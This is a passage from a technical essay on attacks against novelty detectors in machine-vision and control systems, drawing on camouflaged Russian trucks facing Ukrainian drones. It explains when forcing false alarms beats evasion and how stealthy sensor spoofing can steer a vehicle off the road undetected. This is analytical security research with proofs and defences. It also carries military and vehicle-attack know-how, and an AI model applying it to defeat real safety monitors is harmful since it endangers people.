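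Some defences also overlook forced alarms. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, tested ATOM, which was designed to resist attacks only on unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar ones, ATOM's AUROC was 91% without an attack, 50% under evasion and 3% under forced alarms. Their own method, trained against both attacks, scored about 67% under either attack.

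Those laboratory attacks cause false alarms by making familiar images look unfamiliar to the detector. An opponent can also paint the truck so that it really is unfamiliar. The alarm is then correct, and a better detector would raise it more reliably.

### Zebra stripes against the Hornet

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting pictures of army trucks in bold "dazzle" paint, named after a scheme the British navy introduced in 1917 to mislead submarine crews. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes Ural and KAMAZ trucks painted in two patterns, fairly straight stripes and leaf-like swirls. The paint covered most outer surfaces, including the wheels.

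The bloggers said the paint was meant to confuse drones such as the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against supply trucks. The Hornet is made of polystyrene and reportedly costs $6,000. NV's *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (2026) reports that the operator confirms a target and places a cursor over it. The drone's software then locks on and steers into the target, even if the driver speeds up or swerves.

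Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint "pushes the vehicles 'out of distribution'". He expects any one pattern to work only briefly. Ukraine's developers would need to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted trucks, and the Russians could then change the pattern. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that the patterns would certainly affect performance if they were missing from the drone's database.

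No published test shows how the Hornet's software handles a striped truck. The claim that a classifier fails on this paint rests on expert judgement, and no public information shows whether the drone has a novelty detector. Even without a detector, the paint could protect a truck by keeping the classifier's confidence too low for a strike, which is roughly how Newdick explains it. If the drone does have one, the classifier might label the truck correctly and the system would discard the label. An observer on the road could not tell which had happened.

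The paint probably doesn't achieve much. In Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a republished France 24 article, the researcher Branka Marijan points out that stripes do little against a thermal camera. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's own group, notes that people still fly battlefield drones remotely, and Newdick observes that the paint makes a truck more conspicuous to human operators. He thinks it would mainly help while a drone is searching by itself.

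Russian bloggers also had doubts. According to Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026), the channel Two Majors reported that the chatbots Perplexity, Gemini and Grok recognised both the truck and the camouflage. Those are large general-purpose systems, so the result is weak evidence of how the software on a $6,000 drone would perform.

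Ukrainian crews dismiss the stripes in public, as one would expect. *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (UNITED24 Media, 2026) quotes a regiment commander promising to hit "zebras, ostriches, rhinos", and the Hornet crew that NV visited said they welcomed the painting. Euromaidan Press cites the mapper Clément Molin, who counted 600 trucks destroyed or damaged in June (20 a day) and another 240 in the first week of July (34 a day). The paint clearly did not stop the campaign. But Ukraine was also flying more drones, and these totals do not separate striped trucks from plain ones, so they cannot show whether the paint saved any.

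The idea predates the stripes. Around August 2023, Russia began laying old tyres on the wings of bombers and strike aircraft, probably to confuse missiles and drones that match sensor images against stored ones. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. The remark supports this explanation but includes no failure rate.

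### The threshold dilemma

Raising the detector's threshold reduces misses but also makes alarms easier to force. For example, an ordinary military truck might score 0.82 on the drone's detector and an unfamiliar vehicle 0.41.

| Threshold | Rise the unfamiliar vehicle needs to pass | Drop the ordinary truck needs to set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
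| 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Each row adds up to 0.41, the gap between the two scores. The threshold only divides that gap between the two attacks. If opponents can shift a score by *s* in either direction, a threshold *t* stops both attacks only if

$$0.41 + s < t \le 0.82 - s$$

which requires *s* to be below 0.205, half the gap. Against a larger shift, the designer has to choose which attack to allow. A detector that separates the two vehicles more widely would help, but only until opponents find a way to shift the score further.

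The two shifts may not be equally hard to produce. To pass as familiar, a vehicle has to resemble something in the training data, but it can look odd in countless ways, and the painter can try one without access to the network. *ConfGuard* (2026) found a large imbalance in software that schedules machine maintenance. The attack could typically lower a prediction by 67 operating cycles, which leads to needless maintenance, but could raise it by only 8.8. Computed changes to images show no such imbalance. An ordinary detector in Lyons Keenan and colleagues' tests had an AUROC below 1% under either attack.

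Waiting for several strange frames before acting filters out chance false alarms, but it does not protect against a truck painted to set off the detector, because the truck looks strange in every frame. A proof that small pixel changes cannot set off the alarm would not help either, because new paint changes the pixels far more than such proofs allow.

Al-Eryani reaches a similar conclusion for a simulated mobile network in which an attacker corrupts some of the monitor's measurements. A monitor that relied on one plausible reading never triggered the fallback, and the load rose to 53 times the safe limit. A monitor that triggered the fallback whenever the readings were ambiguous did so at step 5. A better one, which checked every state consistent with the readings, triggered it at step 13. The last two kept the network safe, but an attacker willing to push the load to the trigger point can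 still force the fallback at will, causing a loss of service instead of a safety failure.

### When an alarm is worth more than evasion

The value of a forced alarm to the opponent depends on the fallback. Suppose the opponent gains 10 points for each truck that gets through, and can either disguise a truck as a civilian one, which works half the time, or paint it garishly, which sets off the alarm 90% of the time. If the chosen method fails, the drone destroys the truck.

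If the fallback is harmless, the drone holds fire, keeps circling and sends the picture to an operator, who recognises the truck eight times out of ten and orders a strike. Flying home is a harmful fallback because it leaves the road unwatched while this truck and three others drive past.

| Fallback | Average gain from evasion | Average gain from a forced alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless: an operator checks | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8 |
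| Costly: the drone goes home | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.9 × 40 = 36 |

The owner therefore prefers to evade the detector when the fallback is harmless and to set it off when the fallback is harmful. With the harmful fallback, the paint would be the better choice even if it set off the alarm only 13% of the time. An opponent who wants the machine to do something wrong, such as attack a school bus, has to evade the detector under either fallback, because an alarm would prevent the attack.

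The fallback is harmless only while the operator has time to look. If an overworked operator missed more than 56% of the painted trucks, setting off the alarm would become the opponent's better choice here too. One person may be able to oversee several Hornets at once, according to RFE/RL, and an opponent could add to the workload by scattering striped tarpaulins along the road. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes the same risk in a hospital, where an attack that makes the model uncertain could overload staff and equipment with unnecessary analysis.

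Fallbacks in civilian systems are often disruptive or dangerous. Lyons Keenan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that slows down or changes route because an attacker has made a clear road look hazardous. An opponent who could make the monitor reject every landing spot could bring the landing drone down over traffic, because its last resort is to cut its motors and open a parachute. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists overzealous guards as a possible cause of unsafe behaviour in the wider system, and *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (2020) warns that overly conservative criteria can destabilise an otherwise safe system. Both warnings apply even without an attacker, but an attacker can make these rare failures frequent.

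Forced alarms can also make later evasion easier. After a week of pointless returns, the drone's crew might lower the threshold from 0.60 to 0.45. To avoid an alarm, an attacker would then need to raise the unfamiliar vehicle's score of 0.41 by only 0.04 instead of 0.19.

### Retraining on the new pattern

Engineers can respond to a new paint scheme by adding images of it to the training data, but a crew can repaint a truck without collecting any data. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University told France 24 that Ukraine could update its algorithms after encountering enough painted trucks. Simulated images could speed this up, but Newdick doubts developers could keep pace with an endless supply of patterns.

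If a drone has a novelty detector, retraining only the classifier is not enough. The classifier would label the striped truck correctly, and the detector would still flag it and trigger the fallback. The engineers have to add the stripes to the detector's record of familiar inputs as well, which makes other things more familiar too. Take a detector that scores strangeness by the distance to the nearest training image, using fixed features. After the update, the distance is

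$$d_{\text{new}}(x) = \min\{d_{\text{old}}(x),\, d_{\text{stripes}}(x)\}$$

where the last term is the distance to the nearest striped truck. This can never exceed the old distance, so at the same threshold the detector accepts everything it accepted before, plus anything close enough to a striped truck. A delivery van with a bold striped logo might have been 9 units from the nearest training image and be only 2 from a striped truck. If the limit is 5, the detector used to flag the van and now accepts it. Other detectors change less predictably, especially if engineers retrain the features as well, but they too have to make room for the stripes.

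If the classifier now associates stripes with military trucks, it may also label that van as military, and the detector no longer blocks the mistake. Marijan similarly warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern could flag a civilian vehicle's logo or something printed on a building as a target. De Cubber gives the example of a system trained on military buses, which should not generalise to school buses. Newdick suggests that drones could learn to target the stripes because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, but that would no longer be true if someone painted stripes on a civilian lorry.

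The engineers could include striped civilian vehicles in the new training data, which would help the classifier tell them apart but would further widen the detector's familiar region. They could raise the threshold to compensate, but the next forced alarm would then need a smaller drop in score. The opponent can also use the update to evade the detector. A new type of launcher that the detector would have flagged in plain green might pass if painted with last month's stripes.

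## Limits that hold for every detector

Better scores, hardened training and fresh data can each fix particular weaknesses in a detector, but none of them helps when the opponent's inputs look the same as normal ones. A basic result in statistics makes this precise by bounding any detector's performance in terms of its false-alarm rate and the distance between the opponent's inputs and normal inputs.

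### The bound from hypothesis testing

Let *P* be the probability distribution of normal inputs and *Q* the distribution of the opponent's inputs. Every detector, however complicated, flags some set of inputs *A* and accepts the rest. Its false-alarm rate is *P*(*A*), the chance that a normal input falls in the set, and its detection rate is *Q*(*A*). The total variation distance is the largest gap between these two probabilities over all possible sets:

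$$TV(P,Q) = \max_A |Q(A)-P(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |Q(x)-P(x)|$$

The gap for the detector's own set cannot exceed the largest gap, so

$$Q(A) \le P(A) + TV(P,Q)$$

For a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate, this gives the following limits.

| Total variation distance | Highest possible detection rate | Lowest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% |

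At a distance of 0, the best detector in the world does no better than one that flags 5% of frames at random.

Suppose the drone's normal frames show open road 60% of the time, woodland 30% and villages 10%, while the opponent's frames show them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and half their sum is 0.1. A detector that sees only the type of scene could flag every village, catching 20% of the opponent's frames with a 10% false-alarm rate. Flagging a random half of the villages would lower the false-alarm rate to 5% but catch only 10% of the opponent's frames. The limit at that false-alarm rate is 15%, so even the best detector can fall short of it.

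Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, state the same limit in terms of errors, with the miss rate and the false-alarm rate adding up to at least 1 − *TV*. The detector that reaches this minimum flags every input more probable under *Q* than under *P*. Engineers would need to know *Q* to build it, but the opponent chooses *Q* and keeps it secret.

This limit doesn't explain most of the failures in earlier sections. House numbers and photographs of animals are almost perfectly distinguishable, so their distance is close to 1, yet the density model Glow assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers. Images altered by projected gradient descent probably also differ measurably from natural ones. Those attacks succeed because a detector reduces an image to a single score, which can discard most of the distance. A large distance makes detection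 possible in principle, but a given detector may still fail. For example, an opponent who keeps exploiting one known error can evade a detector even though the distance is large.

### Replaying genuine recordings

In a replay attack, the opponent records genuine sensor data and later feeds it to the system in place of the live data. A convoy could drive down a road while the drone's controller receives yesterday's pictures of the same road, empty. If the recording was made under normal operating conditions, each frame is an ordinary draw from *P*, and the distance is 0. A detector that scores frames one at a time will flag 5% of the replayed frames, the same rate as for live ones. Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, conclude that replay bypasses detectors completely and that defending against it requires something other than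 a detector.

That conclusion depends on what the detector observes. Suppose half of all normal frames show daylight and half show darkness, and the opponent replays old frames without regard to the time. The replayed frames have the same split, so the distance between the distributions of normal and replayed images is 0. Now suppose the detector also has a clock. Normal data contains only two of the four combinations of image and time, light by day and dark by night, at 50% each, while replayed data contains all four at 25% each. The distance rises to 0.5, and a detector that flags darkness at noon and daylight at midnight catches half of the replayed frames with no false alarms.

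Memory of earlier frames can help a detector notice a replayed recording. Camera noise makes it very unlikely that two live frames will match in every pixel, so an exact repeat is suspicious. The picture may also jump when the recording begins. If the drone turns left but the road stays still in the image, the camera data contradicts the drone's commands and motion sensors. The system can also add a secret signal to the scene that an old recording would lack.

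Small differences can also add up over time. If frames are independent and each frame's distribution is at a distance of 0.1 from normal, the distance over 20 frames can be as high as 1 − 0.9^20, or about 0.88. But if the distance is 0 for each independent frame, pooling more frames leaves it at 0.

An opponent can remove many of these clues by replaying unseen footage from the right time of day and starting the replay while the drone hovers over a quiet scene. The relevant distance is always between complete records, including times, commands and data from every other sensor the detector can consult.

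A lack of alarms can reveal an attack. Hashemi and colleagues studied a standard detector for control systems, which predicts each sensor reading and raises an alarm if the squared error, scaled by its normal variation, passes a threshold. An opponent who can rewrite the readings can keep this error below the threshold forever, in what they call a zero-alarm attack. But normal noise occasionally sets off the alarm, so a long run without alarms is unusual. If frames are independent and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the chance of 100 frames in a row without an alarm is about 0.6%. At 20 frames a second, an operator could become suspicious after five seconds.

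A hidden attack, also described by Hashemi and colleagues, avoids this by setting off the alarm at its usual rate. But it matches only that one statistic. The errors could still cluster just below the threshold or be enormous when they exceed it, and a detector that examined their whole distribution might catch the attack. To evade every possible detector, the opponent must bring the total variation distance close to 0.

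### A standard for stealth against any detector

Khazraei and colleagues ask whether an opponent can meet that standard while also steering a machine into danger. Stealth matters because many control systems start a recovery procedure once they detect an attack. Their model of a vehicle or other machine (the "plant", in control theory) is

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + B u_t + w_t, \qquad z_t = G(x_t), \qquad y_t = C x_t + v_t$$

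The state $x_t$ might contain a car's heading and its position in the lane. The function *f* describes how the state would change without control, $u_t$ is the control command, *B* translates the command into motion, and $w_t$ is random disturbance such as wind. The camera *G* turns the state into an image $z_t$, and the other sensors give readings $y_t$ with noise $v_t$. A controller, which may be a neural network, computes the command from the image and the readings. The anomaly detector receives the full history of the readings and of the positions that a perception network has estimated from the images.

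An attack is strictly stealthy if, at every moment, no detector has a detection rate above its false-alarm rate. It is ε-stealthy if no detector's detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than ε. If ε is 0.1 and a detector's false-alarm rate is 5%, its detection rate cannot exceed 15%.

Total variation distance is awkward to calculate for long sequences, so the paper uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(*q*/*p*) over the opponent's data, where *q* and *p* are the two probability densities. The KL divergence of a sequence is the sum of the contributions from its steps. It also limits the total variation distance:

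$$TV(P,Q) \le \sqrt{1-e^{-KL(Q\|P)}}$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε and rearranging gives the condition for ε-stealth:

$$KL(Q\|P) \le \log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon^2}$$

This is about 0.010 for an ε of 0.1, and 0.288 for an ε of 0.5. Meeting the condition guarantees that an attack is ε-stealthy, but an attack can be ε-stealthy without meeting it. In the example with roads and villages, the KL divergence is 0.047, which guarantees stealth only for an ε of about 0.22, although the true distance is 0.1. An attack is strictly stealthy if and only if the divergence is 0.

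The limit on the KL divergence applies to the whole record, however long the attack lasts. Khazraei and colleagues contrast this with an earlier definition that let the divergence grow steadily with time. Under that definition, a detector that ran for long enough might eventually catch an attack that counted as stealthy.

### How false images can hide a growing drift

The opponent reports a false state, equal to the true state minus an offset $s_t$, and alters the camera image and the other readings to match it. The controller then corrects the false state while the true state moves away.

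A one-dimensional example shows why this can work. Suppose that, without control, any displacement grows by 20% at each step. The controller pushes back by 0.7 times the reported position, so that under normal conditions

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t - 0.7x_t + w_t = 0.5x_t + w_t$$

and displacements halve at each step. The opponent starts with a tiny offset and multiplies it by 1.2 each time, copying the uncontrolled motion. The reported position $e_t = x_t - s_t$ then follows

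$$e_{t+1} = 1.2x_t - 0.7e_t + w_t - 1.2s_t = 0.5e_t + w_t$$

The reports follow the normal rule exactly. They look like those of a healthy, well-controlled machine because the controller is controlling the false position. Meanwhile, an offset that began at 1 mm reaches 9.1 metres after 50 steps, which take 2.5 seconds at 20 steps a second.

The attack's only statistical trace is the 1 mm jump at the start. If the random disturbance has a standard deviation of 1 cm, the jump is a tenth of a standard deviation, and the total variation distance for the whole record is about 0.04. A detector with a 5% chance of a false alarm over the run therefore has at most a 9% chance of catching the attack, however long the run lasts. Starting at 0.1 mm would lower the distance to about 0.004 and delay the same drift by only 13 steps. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022)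 applies the same method to systems without cameras and also finds that shrinking the starting offset can bring the attack arbitrarily close to undetectable.

The attack needs an unstable plant, one whose errors grow if they aren't corrected. If displacements shrank by 20% a step without control, the offset would shrink too, and the attack would fail. A more unstable plant reaches the unsafe region sooner, which leaves less time for an unusual disturbance to disrupt the attack.

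In many nonlinear systems, a good controller makes the attack harder to detect. The effects of the true state and the offset do not subtract exactly in these systems, so each step leaves a small error in the reports. A controller that quickly returns the reported state to normal keeps these errors from building up. An opponent with an exact, up-to-date estimate of the true state can cancel them completely. An opponent with only the equations of motion may have to choose between staying hidden and doing more damage. In linear systems like the example, the equations are enough to avoid this trade-off.

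### Simulated attacks and their assumptions

Khazraei and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car driving at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). A neural network steered the car using road images and a noisy heading measurement. The attack began with offsets of 1 mm in position and 0.001 radians in heading. In the paper's linear model, that heading offset makes the position offset grow by 2.5 cm a second, so a car with 85 cm to spare on each side would leave its lane after about 34 seconds. Reversing the sign of the offsets sent the car to the other side of the road.

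The car had two anomaly detectors, one that judged each prediction error separately and one that kept a running total. Both had thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate. Over 1,000 runs, the average alarm rate during the attack was the same as before it.

The attack made the false images by shifting each live image a few pixels left or right. The paper also suggests storing pictures of the road taken at various distances from the lane centre, and sending whichever best matches the false position. This would be a more capable form of replay, because the pictures would change with the car's movements.

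The other simulation was of an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its end, with a camera that measured its angle. The attack tipped the rod into the unsafe region while the detector's error signal stayed at its usual level. When the attacker's estimate of the rod's state was less accurate, the error signal rose and the attack became easier to detect.

These experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem's phrase "any detector" suggests, because they tested standard detectors that received the perception network's estimate instead of the image. Shifting a photograph sideways leaves a missing strip at the edge and moves near and far objects by the same amount. A real change of position would do neither, so a detector that examined the pixels might detect the manipulation. The theorem covers such a detector only if the opponent's image is exactly what the camera would have recorded from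 the false position.

The opponent also needs a lot of access and knowledge. Khazraei and colleagues assume that the opponent fully knows the plant's dynamics and can replace camera data and, where necessary, other sensor readings, but doesn't need to know the noise levels or how the perception network works. They say that physical spoofing may not be able to produce the required images, so the opponent would have to alter them electronically, for example by installing new firmware on the camera or intercepting its connection to the controller. They cite cases in which people installed custom firmware on Hyundai and Tesla vehicles. Hashemi and colleagues make similarly strong assumptions, and compare designing for such an opponent to designing a building for a thousand-year earthquake.

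Some of this access may be easier to get than the paper suggests. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) reports research in which visual spoofing added or removed objects in a drone's camera feed in real time, without direct access to the drone's internal systems. But adding an object is much simpler than replacing every image with a consistent view from another position.

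Practical attacks can also become detectable. *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature* (2024) tested an attack on the software that estimates a drone's position. The attack stayed hidden from two detectors throughout missions in which the drone flew in a line or a circle. When the drone was supposed to hover, the attack pushed it an average of 17.72 metres off position before becoming detectable, which is still far enough to hit a building. The simpler attacks used for comparison did not stay hidden on any mission.

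### A robust detector contains a robust classifier

Total variation distance is of little use for analysing an opponent who makes small changes to a particular image, since the altered images may be distinguishable in principle. For that case, Tramèr (2022) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting altered images is as hard as labelling them correctly, if computing time is ignored and the classifier has to withstand perturbations only half as large as the detector does. Many researchers had assumed that detection was easier.

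Suppose a system labels an original image correctly, and either labels correctly or rejects every version of it within a budget of 8/255. Tramèr turns this system into a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes of up to 4/255:

1. Run the system on the altered image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within 4/255 of the altered one for any that the system accepts, and use the label of that image.

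The search always succeeds because the original image is within range and the system accepts it. Any accepted image the search finds is at most 4/255 from the altered image, which is at most 4/255 from the original. The accepted image is therefore within 8/255 of the original, where the system never gives a wrong label.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two wrong digits, because two errors never turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

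The classifier is useless in practice because nobody knows an efficient way to search all the images it must consider. A budget of 4/255 allows nine values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a small photograph, or about 10^2,931 images. The construction is still a useful check on published claims because it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. If so, a detector that implies a classifier far better than any known one is probably not as good as its designers believe.

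Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best available in 2022. For example, the original Mahalanobis detector's reported results on CIFAR-10 at 20/255 implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy under attack at 10/255, when the best known classifier reached 59%. Another detector reportedly missed at most 5% of attacks on handwritten digits, even though the attacker could change an image by more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. Within that limit, an attacker can often substitute a genuine image of another digit, which no detector could tell from normal input.

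The likely explanation is poor testing. Researchers had tested most of the 14 detectors only against attacks that were not designed to evade them, and stronger attacks later broke several. By contrast, where researchers had mathematically proved the robustness of their detectors and classifiers, the best results agreed with Tramèr's relationship to within about two percentage points.

The reduction does not prove that robust detection is impossible. It also works in reverse, so a classifier that withstands changes of 4/255 yields an equally inefficient detector that withstands changes of 8/255. The reduction counts every rejection of an altered image as a success, so a system could meet Tramèr's definition and still be easy for an attacker to shut down by forcing alarms.

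### Correcting a label instead of flagging the input

If detection is so hard, engineers might try to work out the right answer instead. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares the two approaches. A defender trains a model and reveals it to an attacker, who sends back a batch of inputs. In detection, the defender must flag the batch unless almost all of the model's answers are correct. In mitigation, the defender may replace the model's answers with better ones, and has to flag the batch only if too many of those would also be wrong. In both cases, the defender may only rarely flag normal batches.

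For classification, they prove that a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. A detector is trivial to convert into a mitigator, because the defender can keep the model's answers and the flag. To build a detector from a mitigator, the defender computes the improved answers and compares them with the model's. Each input has only one correct label, so wherever the two answers differ, at least one is wrong. If the target error rate is 1%, the defender flags a batch of 100 images when the answers differ on more than four.

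Unlike Tramèr's, this conversion is fast, and it works for any kind of input, with no limit on how much the attacker may change. But it loses some accuracy, since the tolerated error rate can rise sevenfold and the permitted chance of flagging a normal batch can rise eightfold.

The drone's network is a classifier, so the result applies to it. A reliable method of correcting manipulated labels would also provide a reliable detector. The theorem doesn't establish whether either is possible.

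The equivalence between detection and mitigation does not hold for generative tasks such as writing text, where many answers can be correct and a disagreement between two answers doesn't show that either is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task in which mitigation works but detection is impossible. Its inputs have levels of difficulty, and every correct answer is a harder input. The attacker feeds the model's answers back into it until it fails, then encrypts the resulting input to hide its difficulty. A defender can still answer correctly by collecting fresh data, about the square root of the amount used in training, but can't tell the hard input from a normal one. The proof assumes that standard types of cryptographic tool are secure. Because the task is artificial, the result shows that the two defences can differ but not how often they do.

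### Opponents with paint and plywood

None of these theorems shows that a physical opponent can make the distance small. A decoy that passes for real from high altitude may be easy to recognise from 50 metres. A decoy builder cannot repaint decoys between frames to match the drone's changing viewpoint, whereas an opponent with access to the data stream could alter each frame.

Extra sensors can increase the distance but never reduce it, because a detector can ignore them. Suppose 90% of real military trucks on a road have warm engines, compared with 5% of decoys. The distance based on engine heat alone is then 0.85. A detector that flags cold trucks would catch 95% of the decoys but also flag 10% of the real trucks. If the decoy makers install heaters in 90% of their decoys, this distance falls to 0, and the detector must use another difference, such as the pattern of the heat.

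Concealment may get closer to the limit than decoys do, because a picture of a fully hidden truck is an ordinary picture of woodland. Hiding the truck requires no knowledge of the detector, but the truck can't stay hidden if it has to deliver supplies.

The bound also applies to forced alarms, where it limits the opponent. To set off a detector 90% of the time when its false-alarm rate is 5%, the opponent's inputs must be at least 0.85 away from normal, which is easy to achieve with bold stripes.

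Nobody knows the distributions of real trucks and decoys, so nobody can calculate the exact distance between them, but engineers can find a minimum by experiment. If a detector catches 70% of a representative set of decoys with a 5% false-alarm rate, the distance for those decoys is at least 0.65, allowing for sampling error. If it catches only 5% at the same false-alarm rate, the decoys may be almost perfect, or the detector may be bad.

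## Guarantees for small, bounded changes to the input

Unlike a failed attack, a certificate proves that a detector is secure, but only for a particular image and perturbation budget. It is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget, however the attacker finds it, can push the detector's output past a stated bound.

Suppose the unfamiliar vehicle scores 0.41 on the drone's detector, and the threshold for acceptance is 0.60. A certificate proves that the score will stay below 0.55 if each pixel value changes by at most 0.01, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. No such change can then get the vehicle accepted. If the best provable bound were 0.70, we would not know whether such a change could.

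*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) describes a network that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, none of which includes apes. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, the paper proves that no change of up to 0.01 could raise the network's confidence in any class to 22.7%. With ten classes, the top confidence is always at least 10%, so this bound guarantees that the network's confidence stays low.

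### Interval bound propagation

The proof passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and inputs 0.5 and 0.2. Its output is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. If each input can change by up to 0.1, the first lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. The output is highest when the first input is high and the second is low, which gives 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. The opposite case gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the output always lies between 0.5 and 1.1.

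These limits become the input ranges for the next layer, and so on to the end of the network. For layer *l*, the upper limit is

$$\overline{x}^{(l)} = \sigma\big(W_+^{(l)}\,\overline{x}^{(l-1)} + W_-^{(l)}\,\underline{x}^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\big)$$

where $W_+$ holds the positive weights, $W_-$ the negative ones, *b* the constants that the layer adds, and σ is an activation function that never falls as its input rises. Swapping the upper and lower limits on the right-hand side gives the lower limit. The whole calculation takes roughly twice as much work as running the network normally.

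The limits are always valid but can be much too wide. Suppose a second neuron has the same weights and inputs as the first, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as independent and gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6. This extra width tends to build up with depth, so engineers have to train the network specifically to keep the ranges narrow. According to *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025), such methods worked with only a few types of network until very recently.

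### A classifier with certified low confidence

Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), uses the classifier's highest softmax probability as its familiarity score. Interval bounds limit how far one class's raw score can exceed another's, which limits this confidence. If no raw score in a three-class network can exceed another by more than 1, confidence cannot exceed 1/(1 + 2/*e*), or 58%. Training lowers this limit around images from a collection of 50 million web photographs, while the network also learns to classify familiar images.

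The table shows AUROC for three kinds of familiar images. The attacker alters only the unfamiliar ones. The true worst case lies between the last two columns, since the attack may not have found the most damaging changes and the proven bound may be loose.

| Familiar images | Budget | Unfamiliar images | No attack | Best attack found | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.03 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
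| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | Clothing | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | Handwritten letters | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |

The guarantee for house numbers is almost perfect, but house numbers look nothing like photographs of animals and vehicles. A drone that must tell known vehicles from unknown ones faces a task more like the one in the last row, where the guarantee is worse than chance even though the allowed change is only two and a half brightness levels out of 255.

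The web collection caused part of the problem with CIFAR-10 because it included pictures of its ten classes. Penalising confidence around all the web images also lowered the network's confidence on CIFAR-10 images, and AUROC without an attack fell to 70.0%. The version in the table applies the worst-case penalty only to the 80% of web images that are easiest to bound.

GOOD classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. An earlier network that used interval bounds to certify its labels for familiar images classified 71.2% correctly, with a slightly smaller perturbation budget. Certifying low confidence on unfamiliar images therefore seems to reduce accuracy much less than certifying correct labels on familiar ones.

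### Joining a certified discriminator to a classifier

An accuracy of 90.1% is still low for CIFAR-10, and GOOD needs fairly shallow networks to keep its bounds useful. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this problem by leaving the classifier uncertified. Their system, ProoD, adds a small second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability *p*(*i*|*x*) that image *x* is in-distribution. The system's probability for label *y* is

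$$p(y|x) = p(y|x,i)\,p(i|x) + \tfrac{1}{K}\big(1-p(i|x)\big)$$

where $p(y|x,i)$ is the classifier's own percentage and *K* is the number of classes. If the discriminator considers an image unfamiliar, the formula pulls all the labels towards equal probability. The classifier's percentage can never exceed 1, so the final confidence within the budget is at most

$$\tfrac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{x'} p(i|x') + \tfrac{1}{K}$$

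where *x'* ranges over all permitted versions of the image. Only the discriminator needs interval bounds. Suppose the drone has three classes and the discriminator's output for an unknown vehicle provably stays below 0.3. Even if an attacker makes the classifier 100% sure of "civilian truck", the final confidence stays below 2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3, or 53%, and a threshold of 60% still catches it.

Meinke and colleagues used a budget of 0.01 throughout. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was 95.0% accurate. Its AUROC against house numbers was 98.3% without an attack and guaranteed to be at least 53.3% under any attack within the budget. On CIFAR-100, the guarantee against house numbers was only 19.7%. When they tested ProoD on larger ImageNet photographs of nine kinds of animals, with aircraft as the unfamiliar images, AUROC was 99.8% without an attack and the guarantee was 67.4%.

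The strongest attacks tested came within 1.4 percentage points of the guarantees, so a more precise proof technique could raise these figures by at most that much. Larger gains would require a better discriminator or a better way of combining the two networks. The discriminator alone had a guaranteed AUROC of 89.3% against aircraft, but its AUROC without an attack was 92.8%, lower than that of the combined system. A constant added to the discriminator's raw output controls this trade-off. Raising it gives the classifier more influence, which improves performance without an attack but weakens the guarantee.

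### Randomised smoothing

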